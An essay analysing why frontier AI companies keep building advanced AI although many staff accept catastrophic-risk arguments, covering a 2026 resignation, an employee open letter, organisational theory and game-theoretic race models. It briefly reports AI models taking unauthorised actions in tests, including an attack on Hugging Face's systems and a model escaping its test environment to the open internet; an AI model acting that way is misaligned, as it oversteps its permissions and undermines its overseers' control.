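# Why organisations keep unsafe practices after their members accept the risk arguments

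## What members of AI companies believe and what their companies do

Organisations sometimes continue a practice that many of their members consider dangerous. Scholars have offered several competing explanations, based on studies of hospitals, government agencies and private firms. The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence became a prominent case in 2025 and 2026, because many of their employees said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, yet the companies kept developing it.

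On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and most costly stage of building an AI model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He believed both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reproduces the full thread.

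Coxon asked why people who believe that AI could kill everyone keep building it, and he gave a different answer for each company. At OpenAI, he wrote, many staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understand the stakes well but "are locked in a race to get there first", because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right about both companies, better arguments might change what OpenAI does but would achieve little at Anthropic, where the staff are already persuaded.

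Two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their own successors.

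Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Marks, developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible developers, and many of them desperately want to slow down.

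The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development and said that this did not mean halting the training of models. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In paddo's reading, the two men agree about the problem but disagree about how to address it.

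In these exchanges, Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic hold the belief. Neither endorsed the charge of irresponsibility, and Hubinger's remark that the company is trying its best counts against it. Marks's claim about seniority would matter if true, because the most worried people would be closest to the decisions, but it is one employee's impression, without supporting figures. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what a company under pressure to race would do later.

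Coxon's account of OpenAI has less evidence to support it. Hubinger and Marks work elsewhere, and paddo lists reactions from inside OpenAI that seem at odds with the account. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for extreme caution, and two members of the safety staff wrote that they too thought the companies should slow down. The other employees could still be indifferent, as Coxon alleged.

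### Four steps between a belief and a decision

A person accepts a risk argument when they believe that a practice carries a serious danger. They can believe this without believing that their own organisation should stop. A practice is what an organisation repeatedly does, such as how it tests, trains and releases its products, and it can differ from what the organisation's policies prescribe. Many practices consist of routines, which are recurring patterns of action, sustained by several people, tools and schedules, that continue when individuals change their minds or leave.

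Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. Pretraining these models requires data, computers, software and a large staff, and it continues when one researcher leaves. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that models were doing more of the work every month, from optimising code to designing and analysing experiments.

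Frontier AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model shows them. OpenAI's framework calls its highest tier of risk "critical", and the company has pledged to pause development at that tier until it can build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

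For an employee's concern to alter any of this, four things have to happen:

1. The employee believes that there is a danger.
2. The employee believes that the organisation should act differently because of it.
3. The employee tries to bring that change about.
4. The people with authority over the practice change their decision.

The sequence can break at any point, and public discussion tends not to distinguish between these points. Coxon complains that many staff at OpenAI have never taken in the danger, whereas his complaint about Anthropic is that people there accept the danger and conclude that a careful company had better reach superintelligence before a careless one does. Someone who reasons this way may be mistaken about the race but is not being inconsistent, and another demonstration that AI is dangerous will not change their mind.

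An employee who thinks the company should slow down still has to choose what to do. Marks stays and does safety research, hoping to make the worst outcomes less likely. Coxon resigned, and in his last post he asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'". Others keep working with mixed feelings. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, explaining a decision to sign a public letter in July, admitted to once wishing that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishing they were harder. Employees who argue, sign letters or resign may still not influence anyone who can start, stop or delay a training run.

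### The letter of July 2026

Penington was one of more than a thousand people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July. It is the largest collection of evidence about what these employees think. The signers write that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. They report that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. The signers see a real risk that capabilities then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", so they think society may need the option of gaining time. They add that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

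Their one request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published, according to a count by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It had 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) summarised it in *Open letters about AI development*, and nearly 1,400 in September, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks also signed. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes approving statements from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

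On the evening of publication Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company's staff had signed. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the results:

| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figures in the last column do not show the proportion of worried staff, and they do not confirm Coxon's contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI.

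The arithmetic is rough. Trask found the signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, and took the headcounts from LinkedIn, a networking site where people enter their own employers. The Google row is the weakest. thezvi takes its headcount to be DeepMind's alone. If so, the share has no clear meaning, because the signers come from all over Google and include a security officer in the cloud business.

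A larger difficulty is that the signers asked for little, and did not ask their employers to slow down. thezvi praised the drafting because it let people sign without agreeing on how grave the danger is or whether the time to act has come. The comments that akrolsmir copied from the letter's website show how much the signers' views differed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, considered good outcomes the most likely ones, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. But Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, described the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, with no known way to control them, as "insane and suicidal". Few of the comments treat the signer's own employer as part of the problem, though Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing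 to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

Accounts differ even on the letter's intention. Marks described it as expressing the desire to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Both accounts may be accurate for the signers each of them knows.

Signing is also public, which distorts the count in both directions. Employees who fully agree with the letter may not sign because they fear how a manager or future employer would react. The website let people withhold their names, and 267 of the first 1,134 signers did, which suggests that some had this fear. At Anthropic, the chief executive's name was near the top of the list, so employees may have felt more comfortable signing than not signing. Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's, which could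 reflect differences in belief, in how safe people felt, or in how the letter circulated in each office.

The letter shows that more than a thousand employees, including some of the people who run these companies, would publicly support preparing for a slowdown. The percentages do not measure how many employees accept the risk argument, and they are not even a lower bound, because some signers doubted there was any danger yet.

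### What staff discuss at work

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies at the time, and four others had previously worked at one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

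All the participants at frontier companies reported regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, and said these were encouraged. One was impressed that leaders raised worries about it unprompted. University researchers said that in academia, a person who raises such scenarios risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The sample is small and far from random. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who find the subject important were presumably more willing to spend an hour on it. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections and recommendations. People can also discuss a danger without believing in it. One company researcher remarked that even colleagues who are not "believers" in human-level AI join in these discussions, and another expected change to be gradual. Still, if the subject were taboo inside the companies, it would be odd for every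 company researcher in the study to report the opposite. The interviews do not show whether staff argue as freely about what their own employer should do.

None of this is a representative survey of any company's staff. The belief is not new. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers at large, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Nolan (2026) reports this result in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* and adds that the figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. By 2026 the people publicly giving such estimates included those responsible for safety research at the companies concerned.

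### What the companies did in the same months

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter. The company told reporters that the new model would be significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable release until then. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Nolan describes both companies as working on stronger models throughout this period.

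Both companies did change their practices to a limited extent. They took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, including an attack on the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. But these changes followed specific accidents, and it is hard to tell whether the beliefs that staff had been expressing for years contributed to them.

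Company leaders also had an argument for continuing. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki published a blog post arguing that making future AI safe will itself require more powerful AI. He also called a race towards self-improving AI risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for every company. A person can hold all these views and keep training models, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

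At least five explanations fit some part of this record:

- Conduct follows belief after all, because the members who accept the danger also believe, on balance, that their own organisation should carry on.
- Competition forbids restraint, because a company that stops alone loses its position to rivals and leaves the danger in the world much as it was.
- Routines run without belief, so that training schedules, product releases and even safety procedures continue whatever the people who carry them out have come to think.
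- The worried lack the power to change decisions, or stay silent because they fear the cost of speaking or misjudge what their colleagues think.
- Danger comes to seem normal by small steps, as each departure from a safety standard that ends without harm makes the next one easier to accept.

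## The view that companies act as their members really believe

One possible answer to Coxon's question is that employees who call a practice dangerous and carry on with it are doing roughly what they think they should. Some people who argue this way hold that most employees have heard the risk argument but do not believe it in any way that could affect their work. Others hold that employees do accept the argument, and have concluded that the danger is smaller if their own company takes part. Coxon suspected that the first was true of OpenAI and the second of Anthropic.

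### Staff who treat the job as a job

The most detailed inside account of how weakly staff accept the risk arguments comes from an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed. Kovarik (2025) had asked there, in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, how an AI company could gamble with the world even if virtually every employee would prefer it not to. In reply, leogao guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not take seriously the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do), and that probably a majority do not take AGI itself very seriously.

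Another reader called this insane, since the heads of the companies say publicly that they could cause human extinction, and wondered whether a taboo kept colleagues from discussing it. leogao thought the silence could be explained without a taboo. In his view, people care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant, and feel no need to settle deep disagreements with the person at the next desk. He thought the average Amazon employee, for example, has no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had worked there. He thought such fast growth was bound to splinter the culture, as recruits from Google or Amazon bring their old habits and gather with others from the same place.

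If leogao is right, most of OpenAI's staff never take the first of the four steps from belief to decision, and the company is not overriding their convictions. But this is one employee's guess, made before the July 2026 letter and the accidents of that summer. It also concerns the majority, who do not decide when a training run starts. Their indifference may explain why nobody stops Pachocki, the company's worried chief scientist, from training models, but not why he wants to train them.

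leogao also described where the worried people go. Many who fear extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often leave, in large part because of stress. In most of the departures he knew of, people had felt sidelined or unhappy. He could name only one person who had arguably lost a job for acting on such beliefs, and he considered that case complicated.

One commenter saw this as a filter. If a company's reputation keeps worried people from applying, and the worried people already inside feel sidelined and leave, the company selects against them whether or not anyone intends it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024), describing people who focus on AGI safety as "increasingly marginalized". His concerns began before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon reinstated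 him. Three board members who focused on safety then lost their seats, which convinced Kokotajlo that his concerns were justified, though he said he did not know what had happened behind the scenes.

In Kovarik's toy example, a plan has a 10% chance of destroying the world, and job candidates' guesses about this figure vary widely. If the company ends up employing only people whose guess is low enough to be acceptable, all of its employees will sincerely but wrongly support the plan. This can happen without any manager intending it, for example if interviewers are only looking for people who fit the culture.

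In a company like that, conduct and belief agree only because the practice has sorted the staff. If staff beliefs drove the company's conduct, persuading a hundred employees of the danger should shift it a little. If sorting is at work, many of the hundred will leave, and people who are not worried will replace them. Kovarik points out that this turnover causes delays and that the replacements are less skilled.

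Even in leogao's own account, career incentives matter as well as belief. People at OpenAI win promotion and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, so alignment research gets a large boost if it also improves a model's capabilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. He thinks this probably explains why so much alignment research concerns current models and not AGI. Even a researcher who fully accepts the danger therefore has a career reason to work on something other than AGI alignment.

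### What people state and what their actions reveal

A deeper version of the claim is that people can be wrong about their own beliefs. *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, a 1991 Harvard Business Review article by Chris Argyris, distinguishes a person's "espoused theory", the rules they say they follow, from their "theory-in-use", the rules an observer would infer from their behaviour. The two are often very different, and the person may or may not know that they conflict. Argyris had developed the distinction with Donald Schön in a 1974 book. Gall (2001), in *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice*, quotes their definitions, including the form they thought every such theory takes: in a given situation, to achieve a given result, do a given thing.

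Argyris spent 15 years studying management consultants. In one case, a manager thought his team could have served a client better and called a meeting to find out why it hadn't. He brought in an outside consultant as a check on himself, had the discussion taped and invited criticism of his own conduct. The team criticised him for about three hours. When he asked what mistakes they might have made themselves, they blamed the client and their managers, and the best suggestion anyone offered was to "promise less" next time. The team members said they believed in continuous improvement, and Argyris did not doubt their sincerity, but in practice they followed a different rule, to avoid embarrassment.

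An AI researcher could be in the same position. They might sincerely say that a company should release a model only when it understands the model well, but in practice follow the rule of releasing whenever a rival is about to. Open letters and interviews collect espoused theories, so they cannot show whether this is happening.

Inferring from people's conduct which theory they act on is difficult. Argyris and Schön compared it to working out the grammar of a language from the way people speak. An early release could result from indifference to the danger, fear of a worse rival, or an order from above. The view also risks being circular. If a person's real beliefs are by definition whatever their actions reveal, then no organisation could ever act against its members' beliefs, and the claim that companies act as their members believe becomes empty.

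The evidence for the theory is also narrower than its fame suggests. *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education website infed, says that Argyris or his associates did the vast majority of the research on these models of behaviour. It also quotes Argyris and Schön accepting that individuals can learn something without their organisation learning it, because the lesson never enters the shared picture that members use to coordinate. So the theory describes a conflict within a person, but Argyris and Schön thought there could also be a gap between the person and the organisation.

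### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic is harder to explain for anyone who thinks members accept the risk arguments only superficially. Its leaders have written at length about why people who fear AI should build it, most fully in Amodei's essays.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called misalignment a risk with a measurable probability, though he thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively and carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he described Anthropic as seeking a middle way. He argues that if nobody careful builds the technology, humanity will lose its benefits or authoritarian states will get it first, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic would therefore try to prove that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

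In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models. He therefore rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice with fixed odds. He expects that a careful company can improve these choices throughout the industry. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and the public can supervise AI better with detailed analyses of the risks. Responsible practices also attract talented people, whom other companies want too.

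Amodei gives hiring as an example of this last effect. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in X.

Amodei also denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Many people, including Coxon and at least one admirer, understand it that way. The computer scientist David Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, summarised the strategy as building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious company sets the norms. Amodei's position is somewhere in between. He says the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull the others up more strongly, but admits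 that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy their rivals' safety practices, though they can fall short of carrying them out in full. Anthropic published a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, called both commitments excellent but found by December that neither company was providing the full access it had promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

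The evidence for the story about recruits is Amodei's own account. thezvi likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead a rival. Anthropic hires for cultural fit, so a candidate who wants the job has a reason to praise X whether or not they care about it, and the rival then overestimates how much X matters to recruits. The rival might still adopt X, which would usually be good, but it could drop X if it learned that few people had chosen an employer because of it.

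### When taking part lowers the risk

The case for taking part comes down to a comparison, and writing it out makes the disagreements easier to locate. Suppose that either a careful firm or a careless rival will lead the field, and let:

- *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the careless rival leads,
- *q* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful firm leads,
- *w* be the chance that the careful firm becomes the leader by taking part,
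- *a* be the risk that it adds by speeding up the race.

If the careful firm stays out, the rival leads and the risk is *p*. If it takes part, the risk is *q* with probability *w* and *p* otherwise, plus the added risk:

*wq* + (1 − *w*)*p* + *a* = *p* − *w*(*p* − *q*) + *a*

Taking part therefore lowers the risk only if *w*(*p* − *q*) > *a*.

With invented figures of *p* = 15%, *q* = 10% and *w* = 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × (15 − 10) = 1.5 percentage points. If the extra competition adds one point of risk, the total falls from 15% to 14.5% and the firm was right to join. If it adds two points, the total rises to 15.5% and the firm should have stayed out. In the table, *w* stays at 0.3 and the other assumptions vary.

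| Assumption | *p* | *q* | Added risk at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| The careful firm is much safer | 15% | 5% | 3 points |
| The careful firm is barely safer | 15% | 14% | 0.3 points |
| AI is twice as dangerous whoever leads | 30% | 20% | 3 points |

The last row may help explain why very worried people keep building AI. When both *p* and *q* double, the gain from taking part doubles too. Someone who reasons this way therefore has a stronger reason to stay after learning that AI is more dangerous than they thought, unless the added risk grows at least as fast as the gain. To change this person's mind, a critic would have to argue that the person's company is no safer than the others, is unlikely to lead, or speeds everyone up by being there.

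This version of the comparison assumes that the careful firm does good only by leading, so it fits the strategy Bau described better than the one Amodei defends. To include Amodei's race to the top, let *r* be the amount by which the firm's example lowers the risk when a rival leads. The condition becomes *w*(*p* − *q*) + (1 − *w*)*r* > *a*. If *r* is two points, the gain in the starting case rises from 1.5 to 2.9 points. Even a firm with no chance of leading can then justify taking part if *r* is larger than *a*.

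Amodei says in a footnote that a company can still drive the race to the top to some extent when it is behind. thezvi objects that a company has less reason to be first if it can influence the others from second place. Amodei would answer that leading gives it more influence. But by his own account leading also speeds up the field, so *r* and *a* rise together, and he does not estimate either in his essays.

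The replaceability argument that leogao reports hearing at OpenAI is weaker than Amodei's claim that taking part does good. Employees there justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they did not, and that another company would carry on if OpenAI stopped. If that were strictly true, an employee's work would neither add nor remove risk, so the argument could only excuse taking part.

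### Who estimates the numbers

Nobody can measure these quantities, and most estimates come from people who work for the companies. A commenter on Kovarik's post wrote that staff at AI companies often expect their employer's survival to reduce the danger, because a company with power can argue for good policies and take cheap precautions that its replacement would skip. The commenter thought this was sensible for anyone who knows their company will use its power well, but worried that so many people at so many different companies believe theirs will.

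Suppose three equally careful firms each think they are the careful one. Each uses the starting figures, estimates that its presence adds one point of risk, and joins because it expects a net gain of half a point. But *p* and *q* are the same, so nobody gains, and the three together have added three points of risk.

The staff of all three companies could still be right if they are comparing their own company with a reckless newcomer that would otherwise take its place, but that comparison needs an argument. If one leading company closed, many of its customers and researchers would presumably go to the other leading companies, so it would have to be safer than those.

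Self-interest can distort the estimates too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei judge how fast AI should advance when his company is winning the race. Before its share sale, Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even Bau, who has long believed in Anthropic and its people, said its rationale had always sounded a little odd to him, and "convenient".

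People with a salary, shares and interesting work at stake will tend to make errors that favour staying, although a convenient belief can still be true. Self-selection adds to this bias. People who think that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals are the ones who apply there, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

A company's beliefs about its rivals may also be self-confirming. Argyris and Schön called a theory "self-sealing" when acting on it produces the evidence for it. For example, a teacher who thinks the pupils are stupid treats them in a way that leads them to give stupid answers. Similarly, a company that expects no restraint from its competitors speeds up, they speed up in response, and the company concludes that it was right about them.

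One of Amodei's replies is that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Bau offers an example. In April 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos model was so good at hacking that it broke out of its test environment and reached the open internet. The company withheld the model from general release and gave defenders of important software early access. Bau had thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019 was theatre, because OpenAI had nothing at stake. With Mythos, a real danger had appeared, and Anthropic was giving up money while competing fiercely with OpenAI.

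This is good evidence that Anthropic's concern can change a release. It is weaker evidence for the whole strategy, because Anthropic had also built the dangerous model and in June announced a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. thezvi considers the wider record mixed, since Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

Amodei has also changed his views in response to events, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. In 2023 he thought slowing AI made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He now wants to slow the improvement of capabilities, and gives two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable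 swarm of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He accepts that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he has invited in evaluators who are meant to check Anthropic's practices independently.

### Whether the careful company is careful enough

The most serious criticism concerns the gap between *p* and *q*. thezvi considers Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate". On that view, Anthropic has drawn its competitors into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a standard of safety that would not be enough even if everyone reached it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky state the extreme position in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, *p* and *q* are practically equal, and no chance of leading, however high, can justify added risk.

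Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why he believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Without a way to discover the mistake, the promise gives little assurance, because a company could keep it sincerely and never stop.

Part of the disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it to advance alignment. Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so in Lifland's view the careful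 company cannot gain that much time by itself or even with its American competitors. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Lifland's proposal points to an option that the comparison leaves out. The formula assumes that a careless rival will go ahead, and covers only whether the careful firm should join. In January, thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* had already criticised Amodei for committing himself to the race on the grounds that others would continue regardless. In December thezvi asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. If he would refuse a pause that everyone else joined, then he is building AI mainly because he thinks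 it is worth building, and his rivals' conduct matters less to his decision than his account of the race implies.

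## The view that competition prevents any one company from stopping

An employee who would welcome a pause by every company may see no point in a pause by their own company alone. On this view, the beliefs of people inside a company make little difference to what it does. Even if the engineers and the chief executive all wanted restraint, the company would still train its next model, because by slowing alone it would lose its position without removing the danger. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by continuing.

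If one company slowed down alone, its losses would compound. Customers would move to a rival's better model. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems would follow them, and investors would favour companies that were growing. With less money, the company could afford fewer computers, so its next model would fall further behind, and governments would have less reason to listen to its warnings. Its rivals would still build the dangerous system, perhaps a few months later.

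Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, in a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Clark told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. But they thought a pause by one company would do little except change who leads the field, according to Quartz.

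Staff at OpenAI have made similar arguments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes researcher Leo Gao (leogao on LessWrong) as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

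Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a weaker version of this view. He thinks that one company can hold back, but that this will not be enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him writing in September that the "idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd". He doubted that any company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind*, he promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but added that broader interventions are required.

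### A race between two firms

An example shows when competition is a good enough reason to race. Two firms each choose whether to slow down or race, and the table gives one firm's payoff in arbitrary units.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm slows | 3 | 1 |
| Firm races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival slows, a firm gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, the firm gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both firms race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

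The example so far leaves out the danger. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe that each racing firm adds, and *L* the loss a catastrophe would cause each firm. Each firm that races then lowers both firms' expected payoffs by *rL*.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm slows | 3 | 1 − *rL* |
| Firm races | 4 − *rL* | 2 − 2*rL* |

In both columns, racing adds 1 to the firm's payoff and subtracts *rL*, so the firm does better by racing as long as *rL* is below 1. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a loss of 8, *rL* is 0.8. Both firms race, and they each end up with 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 instead of 3. Each firm judges its own interests correctly, because it counts the 0.8 that its racing takes from itself and ignores the 0.8 that its racing takes from the other firm.

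If the loss is 12, *rL* rises to 1.2 and the firm should slow down even if its rival does not. Against a racing rival, it loses 0.2 if it slows down and 0.4 if it races, because slowing down reduces its expected loss by more than the benefit it gives up.

For people who think AI could kill everyone, *L* is enormous, so even a small *r* takes *rL* above 1. Competition can explain their decision to race only if *r* is close to zero, meaning that their company's restraint would barely reduce the danger. Clark and Favaro's argument against a lone pause depends on a similar assumption. Assessing that assumption requires knowing how much danger the company itself adds, which the strength of the competition does not settle.

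The danger may also not rise equally with each firm that races. Suppose that one racing firm causes an expected loss of 5 to both firms, and that a second adds only 0.2. If its rival races, a firm gets −3.2 by racing and −4 by slowing, so it races. If its rival slows, it gets −1 by racing and 3 by slowing, so it slows. The firm then has no incentive to break an agreement to slow, and needs only confidence that its rival has stopped racing.

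That confidence depends on what the rival believes. A rival that puts the expected loss from one racer at 0.5 instead of 5 will race whatever the worried firm does. If the worried firm slows, the rival expects a payoff of 3.5 from racing and 3 from slowing. The worried firm knows this and races too. One unworried competitor can therefore keep a worried company racing, and persuading more of that company's staff would not change the outcome.

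### How much safety a racing team gives up

The firms in this example can only race or slow down, but a real company decides how much testing to do and how many precautions to skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

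A team's score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable and less careful team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, which is 60% in this case.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

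The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose that all teams have the same safety level *s* and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

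*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if *µ* is at least *en*

If teams know only their own capability, weaker teams cut safety more to compensate. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below the leader's safety minus Δ. The leader can make this not worth the risk by setting its own safety at Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. In effect, the leader uses its lead to be safer. With a lead of 0.3, it takes only 0.3 of the possible precautions at full enmity and 0.6 at half that enmity.

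Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall probability of disaster. The formulas in the paper give these results for four cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
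| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. A higher *µ* does too, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skipping precautions. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

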